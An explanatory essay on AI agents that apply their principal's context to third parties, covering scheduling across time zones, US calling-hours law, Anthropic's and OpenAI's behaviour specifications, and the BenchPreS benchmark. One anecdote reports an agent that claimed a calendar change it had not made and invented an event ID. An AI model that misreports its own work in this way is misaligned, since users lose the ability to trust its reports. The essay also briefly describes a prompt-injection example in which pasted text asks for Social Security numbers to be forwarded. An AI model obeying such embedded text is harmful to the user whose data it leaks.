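# When AI agents apply their principal's context to other people

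## The error and the people involved

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it place calls, send email, make bookings and buy things as well as answer questions. Much of this work affects people other than the user who asked for it. Suppose a user in New York tells an agent to "call the customer at 9 tomorrow", and the customer lives in Los Angeles. The agent takes the time zone from the user's account settings and calls at 9 a.m. Eastern time, which is 6 a.m. in Los Angeles. The call wakes the customer, though the user presumably wanted to reach someone willing to talk. The instruction didn't specify a time zone, and the agent used the user's when it should have used the customer's.

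The mistake has no standard name, so we call it *wrong-party error* here. The agent fills in a detail from the context of the person it works for when it should use someone else's context.

A few terms make it easier to be exact about who is who. A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows and on whose behalf it acts. The principal may be an *operator*, meaning the business or developer that deploys the agent, or a *user*, the person who gives it the task. A *third party* is anyone the action affects who is not a principal: the customer here, elsewhere the reader of a letter or the person who unwraps a gift. These are roles, and people move between them. If the Los Angeles customer opens the company's support chat the next day, she is a user. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic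 sets out how its Claude models should behave, treat operators and users the same way, by role in the conversation and not by kind of entity. (They also count Anthropic itself as a principal, which rarely matters when the question is what time to ring somebody.)

*Context* means the facts, conventions, norms, law and preferences an agent needs to fill in what its instructions leave open. The instruction "Call the customer at 9 tomorrow," for example, leaves open the time zone, the language, the form of address and what to do if a child answers. The *governing context* for a detail is the context that should settle it, and different details of a single phone call can have different governing contexts.

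### Whose context settles what

Most of the gaps fall under five headings: physical circumstances, language and locale, social norms, law, and preferences.

Physical circumstances are the easy case. The time, weather and road conditions matter to whoever has to be awake, outdoors or at home for a delivery, so the agent should use the conditions where that person is. If the user also wants to join a call, the agent needs an hour that works in both people's cities, such as noon in New York, which is 9 a.m. in Los Angeles.

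Language and *locale* (a place's conventions for language, dates, times, units, currency and addresses) should usually match the reader's. If a New Yorker types 04/03/2027 to mean 3 April, a reader in London will take it as 4 March and turn up on the wrong day.

The recipient's claim is weaker for social norms than for facts such as her local time, though it usually still wins. She will judge the formality of the greeting, the use of first names and the bluntness of a refusal by the standards of her own setting. But the user signs the message and also has a legitimate say in its tone, and people make allowances for foreigners. An email from New York to a client in Osaka need not read as if a Japanese colleague wrote it.

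Which law applies depends on the places and transactions involved, and sometimes on a person's status, so it isn't simply the principal's or the affected person's. Two legal systems can bind the same act. The law where the affected person lives will often apply, even if other laws do too. For example, some places restrict sales calls to certain hours in the recipient's local time. Law also differs from the other kinds of context because a principal cannot waive it, the way a user can tell the agent to skip pleasantries.

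An agent should go by the preferences of whoever has to live with the result. If a user who loves dark roast coffee asks an agent to buy a present for a sister who drinks tea, the agent should buy tea.

The goal and the stakes normally come from the principal's context: why the call happens, what would count as success, how much to spend and what to concede. The third party's context affects only how the agent pursues that goal. Suppose the New York user now has the agent email an offer to a buyer in Munich. The lowest acceptable price and the delivery date come from New York, while the German, the formal *Sie* and the decimal comma in "1.250,00 €" come from Munich. The euro itself could come from either, because the currency in which a seller wants to be paid is part of the deal, and only the way of writing it is a convention. So we can ask whose context the agent used for each detail, but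 not for the email as a whole.

### Moving one person at a time

We can tell whose context an agent used, without looking inside it, by keeping the instruction fixed and changing one person's circumstances. If the customer moves from Los Angeles to Denver, a call meant for 9 a.m. her time should move from noon to 11 a.m. Eastern. If instead the user moves from New York to Chicago, the call should still take place at the same moment. The agent in the opening case ignores the customer's move but makes the call an hour later when the user moves, so the phone in Los Angeles rings at 7 a.m. instead of 6 even though the customer's circumstances haven't changed.

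When a third party's context should determine a detail, that detail should change if only the third party's context changes, and stay the same if only the principal's context changes. Both conditions are needed, as the possible patterns show.

| Customer moves, user stays | User moves, customer stays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Call moves | Call stays put | The agent goes by the customer's clock |
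| Call stays put | Call moves | Wrong-party error |
| Call stays put | Call stays put | The agent uses one fixed time zone for everybody |
| Call moves | Call moves | The agent mixes the two clocks, which is right only if both people must attend |

The change has to be relevant to the detail. Moving the customer to Seattle tests nothing, since Seattle is in the same time zone as Los Angeles. Other parts of the agent's output can rightly change with the user. For example, when the agent reports back on the call, it should give the time in the user's zone. Turning this idea into a scored test takes more care, but the idea is enough to distinguish the error from several things that resemble it.

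One is the plain conversion bug. The agent tries to use the customer's local time but miscalculates it, perhaps by forgetting daylight saving time, and calls at 8 or 10. If the customer were in a different time zone, the time of the call would change too, but it would still be wrong. The 6 a.m. call involves no faulty calculation, and that agent may well answer correctly if asked what time it is in Los Angeles.

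A privacy leak occurs when someone learns something they shouldn't, such as when an agent mentions the user's divorce to a customer. An agent that greets a formal customer in the user's favourite slang reveals nothing worth hiding, but it still uses the user's taste where it should use the customer's.

A user might also write "ring him at 6, I want him too tired to argue". Here the agent has nothing to infer. Whether it should comply is a question about harm, which better knowledge of time zones won't answer.

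Finally, cultural bias can occur without a third party. For example, a user in Nairobi might ask how much money to give at a wedding and get an answer that fits Ohio. The agent has then neglected its own principal's context. If the answer stays the same wherever anyone lives, the error fits the pattern in which no one's context affects the answer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

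Two of the leading developers publish long statements of how they want their models to behave, and both deal with third parties. These documents can show whether the companies have a rule for the 6 a.m. call, but they don't measure what the models do. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, a phrase highlighted in KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

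In the constitution, principals are the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Third parties are people whose *interests* it should give weight to. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a translator. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other person in the conversation is a "non-principal human". Claude should still care about the other person's wellbeing, and in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate toward the other side "without representing their interests". Claude doesn't have to follow the other side's instructions. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them "as information rather than as commands" and consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding what to do for its principals.

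The constitution has rules for third parties' interests and instructions, but Askell and colleagues do not directly address context in these passages. In their example of an interpreted conversation, the agent should clearly speak Spanish to the Spanish speaker, but it must also choose between the familiar *tú* and the formal *usted*. That choice depends on her norms as well as the user's wishes, and knowing that she is a non-principal does not settle it.

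One can still derive most of the right answer from what the constitution does contain. To be helpful, Claude should attend to a principal's final goals as well as the immediate request, and to "background desiderata", the unstated standards a response should meet. A user who wants a sale does not want the customer woken at six. But this reasoning depends entirely on what the user wants, so it is weaker when the user does not care about the other person. Someone writing to an official he will never meet may not care whether she finds the letter rude. Claude would then have only the general concern for non-principals to rely on. It may also help that Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect the user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", since a stranger's early morning is arguably outside that purview.

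The January text still appears to be current. A late November 2026 copy of the version by Askell and colleagues on Anthropic's website opens with the same words as the January document and differs from it in small points of wording.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The previous year's edition (OpenAI, 2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root rules that nobody can override, system rules from OpenAI, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that even hints from context can override. Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority unless someone at a higher level delegates some to them. This would include a customer's email that the agent fetches from a mailbox. The two companies agree on this point.

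On implied intent, OpenAI goes a step further than Anthropic. Its models should interpret an instruction in light of the "plausible implicit goals and preferences of stakeholders", who include third parties as well as users and developers. This comes close to a rule for the 6 a.m. call, because it lets the model consider the customer's likely wish to be asleep when working out what "at 9" should mean. However, the rule covers only how to interpret instructions and doesn't allow the model to go beyond them. A model helping a user through a quarrel with a peer may suggest what to write to the peer, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative.

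The provisions on side effects support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date them to September 2025, when the company added principles for agents that act in the world. Sending an email counts as a side effect. Agents should prefer approaches that cause the least disruption to "non-users" as well as the user. They should also prefer approaches that are easy to reverse, unlike a phone call that wakes its recipient.

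Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and judged it "philosophically and practically similar", so the older wording is probably a fair guide. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports an updated chain of command and a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want. It also reports that one of the five values, "care", includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, which is promising for the customer in Los Angeles. But OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules, and KIberblick notes that style should now depend more on the user's preferences. In a letter to a third party, the reader's norms can conflict with the writer's preferences, and much then depends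 on which norms count as "relevant".

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the rewrite is meant to promote good judgment in situations that instructions do not explicitly address, which is roughly where wrong-party errors happen. Worked examples would help most in *mismatched cases*, where the principal and third party differ on the detail at issue. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. If that is right, a model could learn from all of them and still fail to identify whose norms to follow when two people's norms conflict.

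### Using someone's context without taking their orders

The agent should consult the third party's circumstances but not take instructions from the third party. These rules are compatible, but circumstances and instructions are easy to confuse in practice because people describe their circumstances in the imperative. Suppose the customer wrote yesterday, "Please call after 10 my time, and bring the price down to $400." Both parts are phrased as requests, but the agent should act only on the one about the hour, which describes the customer's circumstances, and leave the one about the price to the user.

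The agent can move the call by an hour on the strength of the customer's "after 10" because the user gave no time zone and wants the conversation to go well, and she knows best when she is free. The price is one of the user's stakes, and her wish for a lower one is not evidence of what he will accept. He keeps authority throughout, so if he replies that he has a flight to catch and the call must be at 9, the agent calls at 9 and perhaps apologises for the hour. OpenAI allowed for something like this in October 2025, when, according to its release notes, it clarified that models may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A booking page with the notice "calls between 10 and 4 only" is a natural candidate.

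Agents can err in either direction. *Over-correction* is using a third party's context, or serving their interests, where the principal's should govern. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. In the compliant response, the assistant drafts the summary, points out the odd request and forwards nothing. A milder failure can happen without an attacker, as when an agent eager to please everyone lowers the price to $400 because the customer would like that.

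The opposite failure gets less attention. An agent that has learned to distrust all outside text might ignore "after 10" as well as "$400". This is a conjecture, since neither company reports it happening. But training a model to refuse hidden commands will not by itself teach it that some of what strangers write should change what it does.

### When the user wants it their own way

Some users will want the 6 a.m. call. A New York broker may have a customer in Los Angeles who trades American shares. The market opens at 9:30 Eastern, which is 6:30 on the west coast, and the customer is at her desk before six. A call at 9 Eastern suits them both, and if an agent moved it to noon, they would lose the morning. Similarly, a firm may send every letter in English because its lawyers need to read them. A grandson may prefer to write to his grandmother in his own clumsy Polish, and she may prefer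 it too. An agent that overrode such choices on the recipient's behalf would be annoying and patronising.

The objection is correct, and it means that the output alone cannot show a wrong-party error. The same call at the same minute can be deliberate or a mistake. But the objection does not justify using the user's context as the default. The broker who says "9 Eastern" has chosen a time zone, while the user in the opening case said only "9" and may never have thought about Los Angeles. Treating his silence as a choice credits him with a decision he may not have made, and the customer suffers for it.

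A harder version of the objection is that the user may have specified the time after all, since people who say "9" usually mean 9 in their own time zone, and that the agent obeyed. This is sometimes true. A speaker's habits are the best evidence of what he means, and an operator can even settle the question in advance by stating in the company's standing instructions that all times are Eastern. But a user can mean 9 Eastern without noticing that this is 6 a.m. for the person he is calling. Under an OpenAI provision that fits this case well, the model should lean toward asking before it does anything potentially costly when the user may have made a mistake in the message.

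OpenAI's defaults suggest two possible standards for how much evidence it should take to show that a user has chosen. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Implicit signals, which can include the user's history, can override defaults about tone and style, but only explicit instructions can override defaults about truthfulness and objectivity. "Write for the person who will read it" could go in either class. If it goes with tone and style, a year of breezy chats with the agent might be enough to override it, and the agent would then write a breezy letter to a tax inspector. Yet those chats are much weaker evidence of how the user wants to address a tax inspector than of how he likes to be addressed. The stricter standard seems better for text that goes to someone else, at least when the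 only contrary signal comes from conversations that had no third party in them.

Asking every time would be tiresome, and Askell and colleagues list needless check-ins on simple agentic tasks among the faults Claude should avoid. Often the agent can state its assumption instead. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the assistant lists in one message what it thinks the user wants, including non-stop flights and a budget. Here the agent could write, "I'll call at 9 a.m. Los Angeles time, which is noon for you." The broker will correct this and most users will not, but either way somebody has chosen the hour. If no reply comes, the agent can compare the harm each wrong guess would do. If the user meant 9 Eastern, calling at noon delays the call by three hours, which is usually bearable. If he did not, calling at 6 a.m. Los Angeles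 time loses some of the customer's goodwill, and calling again at nine will not restore it.

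## Scheduling meetings and calls in another person's time zone

### From "9 tomorrow" to a time

An agent told to "call the customer at 9 tomorrow" has to find the current time, work out which date "tomorrow" is, attach a time zone to "9", and pass the result to a calendar or phone tool in a format the tool accepts. Each step needs a clock or a setting, and these may come from different sources.

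A language model has no clock, so developers put the current time in its prompt or give it a tool that looks the time up. This time is often in UTC, the world's reference time. Airbyte's *Time zones*, the documentation for a service that connects agents to business data, describes a tool that returns the time in UTC. The tool's server never receives the user's time zone, so the agent has to decide what "today" means. Most agent programs use the time zone of their host environment, which could be the user's laptop or a server in another country.

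If the New York user types the instruction at 10 p.m. on a Tuesday in winter, it is already 3 a.m. on Wednesday in UTC. An agent that reads the date off a UTC clock will therefore take "tomorrow" to mean Thursday, when the user means Wednesday.

The day and the hour can even depend on different people's contexts. If the customer is in Tokyo, where it is noon on Wednesday, her next 9 a.m. is on Thursday, which is 7 p.m. on Wednesday in New York. That call is "tomorrow" on the principal's calendar and "9" on her clock, but the agent will find it only by taking the day from him and the hour from her.

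None of these steps supplies the customer's time zone, because the account settings give the user's zone and the clock gives the host computer's. The agent has to find hers in a contact record, a delivery address, an email signature or the working hours she shares through her calendar, or else ask. It has to do this before converting "9" to UTC, because the converted time looks equally plausible whichever zone was used.

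Even with the right time zone, models are unreliable at matching times to phrases. *Why LLMs get dates and times wrong (and how to fix it)* (Shutler, 2026) describes building a scheduling agent at the company Cronofy. Given the current time, the agent could handle "next Tuesday", but it could not reliably tell at 11 a.m. that a 9 a.m. meeting was over. When it saw free slots only as UTC strings and a user said "Thursday at eleven", it chose wrong days, or times several hours off, in no visible pattern. In response, the developers listed every slot twice, once in UTC and once with a local label such as "Thursday at 11am". Shutler is reporting from experience and gives no error rates. If the labels show only the user's local time, the agent will always match "9" to the user's 9 a.m., even if the user means 9 a.m. for the other person. A tool for calling other people could show both local times.

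### Four meetings at 11 a.m.

An agent can choose the right time and still go wrong when it passes that time to a tool. *An Agentic Tale* (RockBot, 2026), a post on developer Rockford Lhotka's blog told in the voice of the agent involved, gives an example. The user wanted a roundtable on 11 March to appear in the calendar at 4 p.m. Central time. The agent first reported the change without making it, and invented an event ID. When the user objected, it sent a request for 4:00 p.m. with the zone America/Chicago. The calendar tool reported success but dropped the zone and treated 16:00 as UTC, which is 11 a.m. in Chicago. The agent kept trying until the calendar had four entries at 11 a.m. and none at 4 p.m. It found the cause when it read an entry back and saw a UTC start of 16:00 next to a local start of 11:00.

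The user's calendar and the event were both in Central time, and the agent asked for Central time, but the tool booked the event in UTC. UTC was nobody's local time, so this was not a wrong-party error, in which one person's context displaces another's. If the user had moved to Denver and asked for 4 p.m. there, the tool would still have booked 16:00 UTC, which fits the pattern of using one fixed zone for everybody.

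The size of the error is also a clue to its cause. The entries were five hours off, which is the difference between Chicago time and UTC during daylight saving time. The 6 a.m. call to Los Angeles is three hours off, which is the difference between the user's time zone and the customer's.

It is one anecdote, told for laughs, though its times are consistent with each other. It also shows how a faulty tool can make a good decision look wrong. If an agent had correctly chosen 9 a.m. Los Angeles time and sent it through the same tool, the phone would have rung at 1 or 2 a.m., depending on the season. Anyone judging only by when the phone rang would have blamed the agent's choice of time zone, so it is necessary to check what the agent sent as well.

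### Clocks that change and weeks that differ

Daylight saving can produce a wrong-party error even when every conversion is correct. London is usually five hours ahead of New York, but in 2026 American clocks went forward on 8 March and British clocks on 29 March, so for three weeks the gap was four hours.

Suppose that in February a New York user asked for a weekly Monday call with a London client who is free only from 2 to 3 p.m. The agent converted 2 p.m. in London to 9 a.m. in New York and saved a repeating event in New York time. On 9 March, the day after US clocks went forward, 9 a.m. in New York was 1 p.m. in London, and the client was at lunch. The agent had converted the time correctly, but had saved the event in the user's time zone even though the client's availability determined the hour.

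If the agent had saved the event in London time, the client would have kept her 2 p.m. and the user would have had calls at 10 a.m. on three Mondays. If he had something else on at 10, the agent could have told him about the clash in February. The agent also needs to store the zone by name ("Europe/London"), not as a fixed offset from UTC. An event fixed at 14:00 UTC would have worked until 29 March and then moved to 3 p.m. in London because of an ordinary conversion bug.

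Working weeks differ between countries, as time zones do. On a Wednesday in summer, a New York user asks an agent to "get a call with the supplier in Riyadh before the week is out". The agent finds Friday at 9 a.m. free in the user's calendar, correctly converts it to 4 p.m. in Riyadh and sends an invitation. But the weekend in Saudi Arabia is Friday and Saturday, so the agent should have proposed Thursday. Checking the supplier's shared calendar may not prevent the mistake, because few people mark their weekends as busy, and an agent that assumes a Monday-to-Friday week will treat a blank Friday afternoon as free time.

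The user's own week still matters for his deadlines. If he needs an answer for a Friday meeting, a reply on Sunday, a normal working day in Riyadh, would be too late. Public holidays cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. England has a bank holiday on the last Monday in August, a week before the American Labor Day, so a calendar that shows only American holidays will make that Monday look like a good day to call London.

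### One zone for the business or one for each recipient

Two existing commercial products differ in whose time zone they use. Their documentation describes what the settings do but gives no data on how often people get calls at the wrong hour.

Newo sells agents that answer phones and take bookings for businesses. Its help page *Change the business timezone* describes one setting that controls all of an agent's time-based operations. The agent uses it to tell whether the business is open, book appointments, choose the number for transferred calls and build a 45-day calendar for interpreting phrases like "tomorrow". Newo tells call centres that serve several time zones to use the zone of their main office.

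This design is right for a restaurant or a dentist, because customers have to come to the premises, which have only one local time. It suits a call centre less well. Suppose a caller in Los Angeles rings a centre run from New York at 9:30 p.m. her time on Tuesday and asks for a call back tomorrow. It is already Wednesday in New York, so a calendar set to the main office's time zone puts "tomorrow" on Thursday. A model could still avoid this mistake by asking where the caller is. Strictly speaking, she is a user while she talks to the agent, so the operator's context is displacing a user's. If the business used the same setting to time outgoing calls, it would create exactly the same problem as the 6 a.m. call.

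Customer.io, whose software sends marketing and service messages, lets senders schedule messages in the recipient's time zone instead of their own. According to *Send messages in users' time zones*, the software first looks for a time zone the sender has stored for the recipient, then for one inferred from automatic location data. If it finds neither, it uses a fallback zone chosen by the sender. If that fallback is the sender's own zone, messages to recipients whose zones are unknown are still scheduled by the sender's clock.

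One-time sends treat missing and invalid time zones differently. If the stored zone is invalid, the recipient gets the message at the same time as the last recipients. This is cautious for a morning message. If the last recipients are in Honolulu, a 9 a.m. message reaches a New Yorker with an invalid zone at 2 p.m. in winter. But an 8 p.m. message reaches the same person at 1 a.m. No fallback is safe for every hour, so an agent that doesn't know the recipient's zone should choose a send time that the fallback won't push into the night, or ask for the zone.

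### The American calling-hours rule

US federal law restricts some calls based on the recipient's local time. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) is the main American statute on unwanted calls, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules under it. Paragraph (c)(1) of 47 CFR 64.1200 allows telephone solicitations to residential subscribers only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the called person's local time (*Delivery restrictions*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations, as of 20 July 2026). Paragraph (e) extends the rule to mobile phones and text messages, to the extent set out in a 2003 FCC order.

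The rule covers only telephone solicitations, which are calls or messages meant to encourage someone to buy, rent or invest in something, so a call about a late delivery doesn't count. It also exempts calls to people who have given prior express permission, calls by or for tax-exempt nonprofits, and calls to people with whom the caller has an established business relationship. A purchase in the past eighteen months or an inquiry in the past three months creates such a relationship, unless either side has ended it. So the rule probably does not forbid the 6 a.m. call if the customer in Los Angeles bought something last year, but it does if she is a stranger on a list of sales leads.

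According to the State of Connecticut's *When can telemarketers call me?*, the state has a narrower window of 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. in the consumer's time zone. Another part of the federal section requires prior written consent before anyone delivers a sales message to a home line in an artificial voice, and an AI agent's synthetic voice probably counts as one. An agent that calls a stranger at noon may therefore comply with the hours rule but break the consent rule.

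Recent rule changes appear to have left the permitted calling hours unchanged. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA Compliance* (2025) does not include the hours in its list of the FCC's October 2025 proposals. The FCC adopted some of those proposals a year later, effective 25 November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, the amendments concern how people withdraw consent and how banks send fraud alerts. The September draft of the order, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), left the other questions from 2025 pending.

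In March 2025 the Ecommerce Innovation Alliance, a trade group of online sellers, complained to the FCC about a wave of lawsuits over calling hours. Its *Petition for Declaratory Ruling and/or Waiver* counts more than 90 from a single Florida law firm since November 2024. National Law Review's *CROCS AFTER DARK* (2026) reports a suit against the shoe company Crocs over marketing texts that included two at 9:19 and 9:20 p.m., shortly after the permitted hours ended. The sellers asked the FCC to confirm that people who agree to receive marketing texts cannot sue over the hour at which the texts arrive. A Delaware court took up the question on 30 April 2026, and the FCC still had not answered when Squire Patton Boggs' *No Calls During TCPA Quiet Hours Unless You Consent* appeared some time later.

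In that case, *King v. Bon Charge*, a woman had texted a keyword to a shop to get a discount code and then received dozens of messages, some in the middle of the night. The judge held that she had given permission by subscribing, so the texts were not solicitations and the hours rule did not apply. Nixon Peabody's *A loud decision on TCPA quiet hours* (2026) notes that the decision does not bind other courts and predicts that some will disagree, since agreeing to marketing texts need not mean agreeing to them at any hour. Whatever the courts decide, an agent should treat these as separate permissions, because requesting a discount code is very little evidence that someone wants to hear from the shop at 3 a.m.

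Other cases limit who can sue. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) describes *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, a July decision about the provision that lets people sue for up to $500 per violation after more than one unlawful "telephone call" within twelve months. The court held that a text is not a telephone call under this provision. It did not defer to the FCC's broader reading, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 that the FCC's interpretations of the statute do not bind courts. *Steidinger* binds only courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *North Carolina Federal Court Dismisses TCPA Text Message Class Action* reports that a federal judge in North Carolina reached the same result on 3 September. Neither decision repeals the hours rule, and people can still sue over voice calls.

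### What an area code shows

The FCC's hours rule depends on where the person being called is, but a caller usually has only a phone number. The online sellers argue that no business can know where a mobile phone is at a given moment. They asked the FCC either to waive the rule for mobile phones or to treat the number's area code as conclusive proof of location.

An area code gives some indication of where a number was first issued, but Bloomberg Government's *Erosion of FCC Power Creates Hurdles to Comply With TCPA Rules* notes that many people have had their mobile numbers for decades and have moved several times since. Travel makes area codes even less reliable as evidence of where someone is. National Law Review's *Alternative Paths* (2025) gives the example of someone who is away in Taiwan, although the commentary favours the area-code approach. It finds some encouragement in a New Jersey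 case in which the court mentioned that the plaintiff's area code matched Pacific time, but concedes that the wording of the rule may not support the area-code approach.

The sellers have an interest in the answer, but their practical complaint is fair. A company that texts a million people cannot ask each of them where they are, and a presumption would at least give it a rule to follow. An agent placing one call can check for better evidence. Suppose the Los Angeles customer grew up in Manhattan and still has her 212 number. An agent that goes by the area code will call at 9 a.m. Eastern and wake her at six, even though it tried to use her context and not the user's. That call would also be legal under the presumption the sellers want. But her delivery address may be in the order history, and last week's email may mention the weather in Los Angeles. The agent should rely first on what she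 has recently said about where she is, then on her address, and on the area code only if it has nothing better.

When the agent can't determine which time zone a person is in, it can pick an hour that works in every zone where they might plausibly be. Nixon Peabody suggests that companies call or text only between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern, which is 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on the west coast. That window works for the contiguous United States but not for Hawaii, where 11 a.m. Eastern is 6 a.m. in winter and 5 a.m. in summer.

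### Who takes the awkward hour

Sometimes no hour suits everyone. A user in San Francisco wants to talk to an engineer in Bengaluru, who is thirteen and a half hours ahead in winter. The agent can rule out 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pacific, which is 12:30 to 6:30 a.m. for her. It could propose 7 a.m. Pacific, which is 8:30 p.m. for her, or 8 p.m. Pacific, which is 9:30 the next morning for her. But it can't determine from her time zone whether she or the user should give up part of an evening.

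Who should take the inconvenient hour depends on who asked for the meeting, who gains from it and who is free to say no, none of which is in a time-zone database. A reasonable default is that the person who wants the meeting takes the worse hour, so a user trying to sell something to a woman in Bengaluru would take the slot at 8 p.m. his time. An agent that commits him to that slot without asking is over-correcting, because it is his evening. If it instead books 8:30 p.m. Bengaluru time without mentioning the hour to him, it imposes on her evening. The agent can show him both slots with both local times and let him choose.

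Someone's agreement to a meeting time does not always mean that it suits her. A job candidate will say that a 10 p.m. interview is fine because she wants the job. An agent that records "fine with evenings" and keeps booking evening calls after she is hired has mistaken politeness for a preference.

With regular meetings, the problem is sharing the inconvenient hours fairly over time. Two people can alternate, but it is harder with three. In December, a weekly call between New York, London and Sydney could be at 4 p.m. in New York, which is 9 p.m. in London and 8 a.m. the next day in Sydney. An agent that minimizes total inconvenience will probably choose a time like this every week, so the colleague in London will always have the call in the evening. The agent could alternate this with 7 a.m. in New York, which is noon in London and 11 p.m. in Sydney. London and Sydney would then take turns,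 but the New Yorker would never have a bad hour. If the agent works for the New Yorker, it should tell him this, because he might not notice.

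## Applying the user's stored style preferences to letters for officials

Assistants with *persistent memory* store facts and preferences about a user and pass them to the model in later conversations. Suppose the New York user once told his assistant to joke more and use plenty of emojis. The model receives that note in every new chat, including one where he asks it to write to the tax office, but the note is weak evidence of how he wants to address an official.

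In the scheduling cases, the agent often lacked a fact it needed, such as the customer's time zone. Here the instruction names the recipient, and any current model can explain that tax officials expect sober letters. The agent goes wrong when it chooses which of the things it knows should shape the letter.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, March 2026, revised October 2026) measured how often this happens. It seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring wrong-party error directly.

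### Ten users and 39 recipients

Yoon and colleagues built 10 fictional user profiles by reworking an earlier privacy dataset. Each profile has about 152 entries, mostly facts such as the user's financial situation. Five are style preferences: a role for the assistant to play, a format, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. These kinds of preference match the options ChatGPT offers for customising its personality.

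The researchers paired every profile with 39 combinations of a recipient and a task. In one, the user resolves a discrepancy with an agent of the IRS, the American tax authority. In others, the user asks a court clerk for an accommodation at a hearing or negotiates a lease with a landlord. The model receives the whole profile and must write only the complete message. Ten profiles, 39 letters and five preferences make 1,950 judgements. Each model wrote every letter three times, and the published rates are averages of the three runs.

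Each judgement combines two answers. Three human annotators independently decided whether the preference belonged in the letter, and the researchers kept only the items on which all three agreed. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, decided whether the letter followed the preference. For example, it checked whether a letter contained a joke, but not whether the joke was suitable. On a sample of 300 items, its verdict matched a human's 88.67% of the time.

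### Two rates

For each preference and letter, let *g* be 1 if the preference suits the letter and 0 if it doesn't. Let *z* be 1 if the letter follows the preference and 0 if it doesn't. The *misapplication rate* (MR) is the share of unsuitable preferences (*g* = 0) that the model applied (*z* = 1). The *appropriate application rate* (AAR) is the share of suitable preferences (*g* = 1) that it applied.

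$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } g=0 \text{ and } z=1}{\text{number of cases with } g=0}$$

$$\mathrm{AAR} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } g=1 \text{ and } z=1}{\text{number of cases with } g=1}$$

Suppose a user has five stored preferences: key points in bold, a humorous tone, a comedian's perspective, a school newsletter layout and the nickname "Rambo". He asks for a letter to an IRS agent, where only the bold type is suitable. If the model puts the disputed amount in bold, jokes about his receipts and signs the letter "Rambo", but ignores the other two preferences, it has applied the one suitable preference and two of the four unsuitable ones. Its AAR is therefore 1/1, or 100%, and its MR is 2/4, or 50%.

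Neither rate means much alone, because a plain letter without bold type would score 0% on both and a letter with all five preferences would score 100% on both. Yoon and colleagues therefore also report AAR minus MR, which would be 100 points for a perfect model and near zero for a model that ignored the recipient.

### What the models wrote

Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48% of the unsuitable preferences and 88.69% of the suitable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Of the ten models, GPT-5.2 had the widest gap between the two rates, but it still applied 40.95% of the unsuitable preferences. With an average of 3.3 unsuitable preferences to avoid per letter, Gemini 3 Pro applied nearly three of them on average and GPT-5.2 more than one.

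In a message to a tenant-screening company, a model writing as a comedian compared the user's empty rental history to a salad bar at a doughnut convention. Another model presented the details of a legal dispute to an attorney as a classroom newsletter. Across the models, nicknames and markers such as emojis appeared in the letters most often, while GPT-5.2 was fairly good at leaving out unsuitable roles and formats. A nickname can do practical harm, because an insurance agent who gets a letter from "Rambo" has to work out whose policy it is.

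Stored preferences sometimes hurt the user too, by making letters less effective. The researchers had a model grade each letter from 1 to 5 on how well it achieved its purpose. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 4.855 without stored preferences to 3.746 with them, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 4.734 even though it applied 61.15% of the unsuitable preferences. A developer who checked only whether letters achieved their purpose would have missed these errors.

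Yoon and colleagues conclude that models with a higher AAR consistently have a higher MR, but their figures show a looser relationship. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.49, and it drops below 0.1 without Mistral 7B, a small older model that applied few preferences of either sort. Six of the ten models have an AAR between 86% and 89%, yet their MR ranges from 41% to 86%. Among the stronger models, following suitable preferences doesn't seem to require following unsuitable ones.

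### Recall, reasoning and two extra sentences

A model might leave out a suitable preference because it failed to find it among the 152 memory entries. To test this, the researchers gave each model the same memory and asked it to list the user's preferences. All ten models listed every one, so the problem is how they use the preferences they find.

Better evidence for the volume control comes from comparing versions of the same model. The researchers tested Qwen3 235B in its ordinary and reasoning versions, and K-EXAONE, a model from LG, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised both the AAR and the MR in each family. The reasoning text gives a possible explanation. In one failure, the model treated the newsletter format, the sarcasm and the nickname "Joker" as a checklist of requirements. In a success, a letter for the US immigration agency, the model checked whether each preference suited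 an official document and dropped those that didn't. This text is consistent with the scores, but it doesn't prove what produced the letters.

The researchers then added two sentences to the prompt. The first was "Only include preferences that are appropriate for the given task." The second told the model to suppress preferences that would violate the task's norms or expectations.

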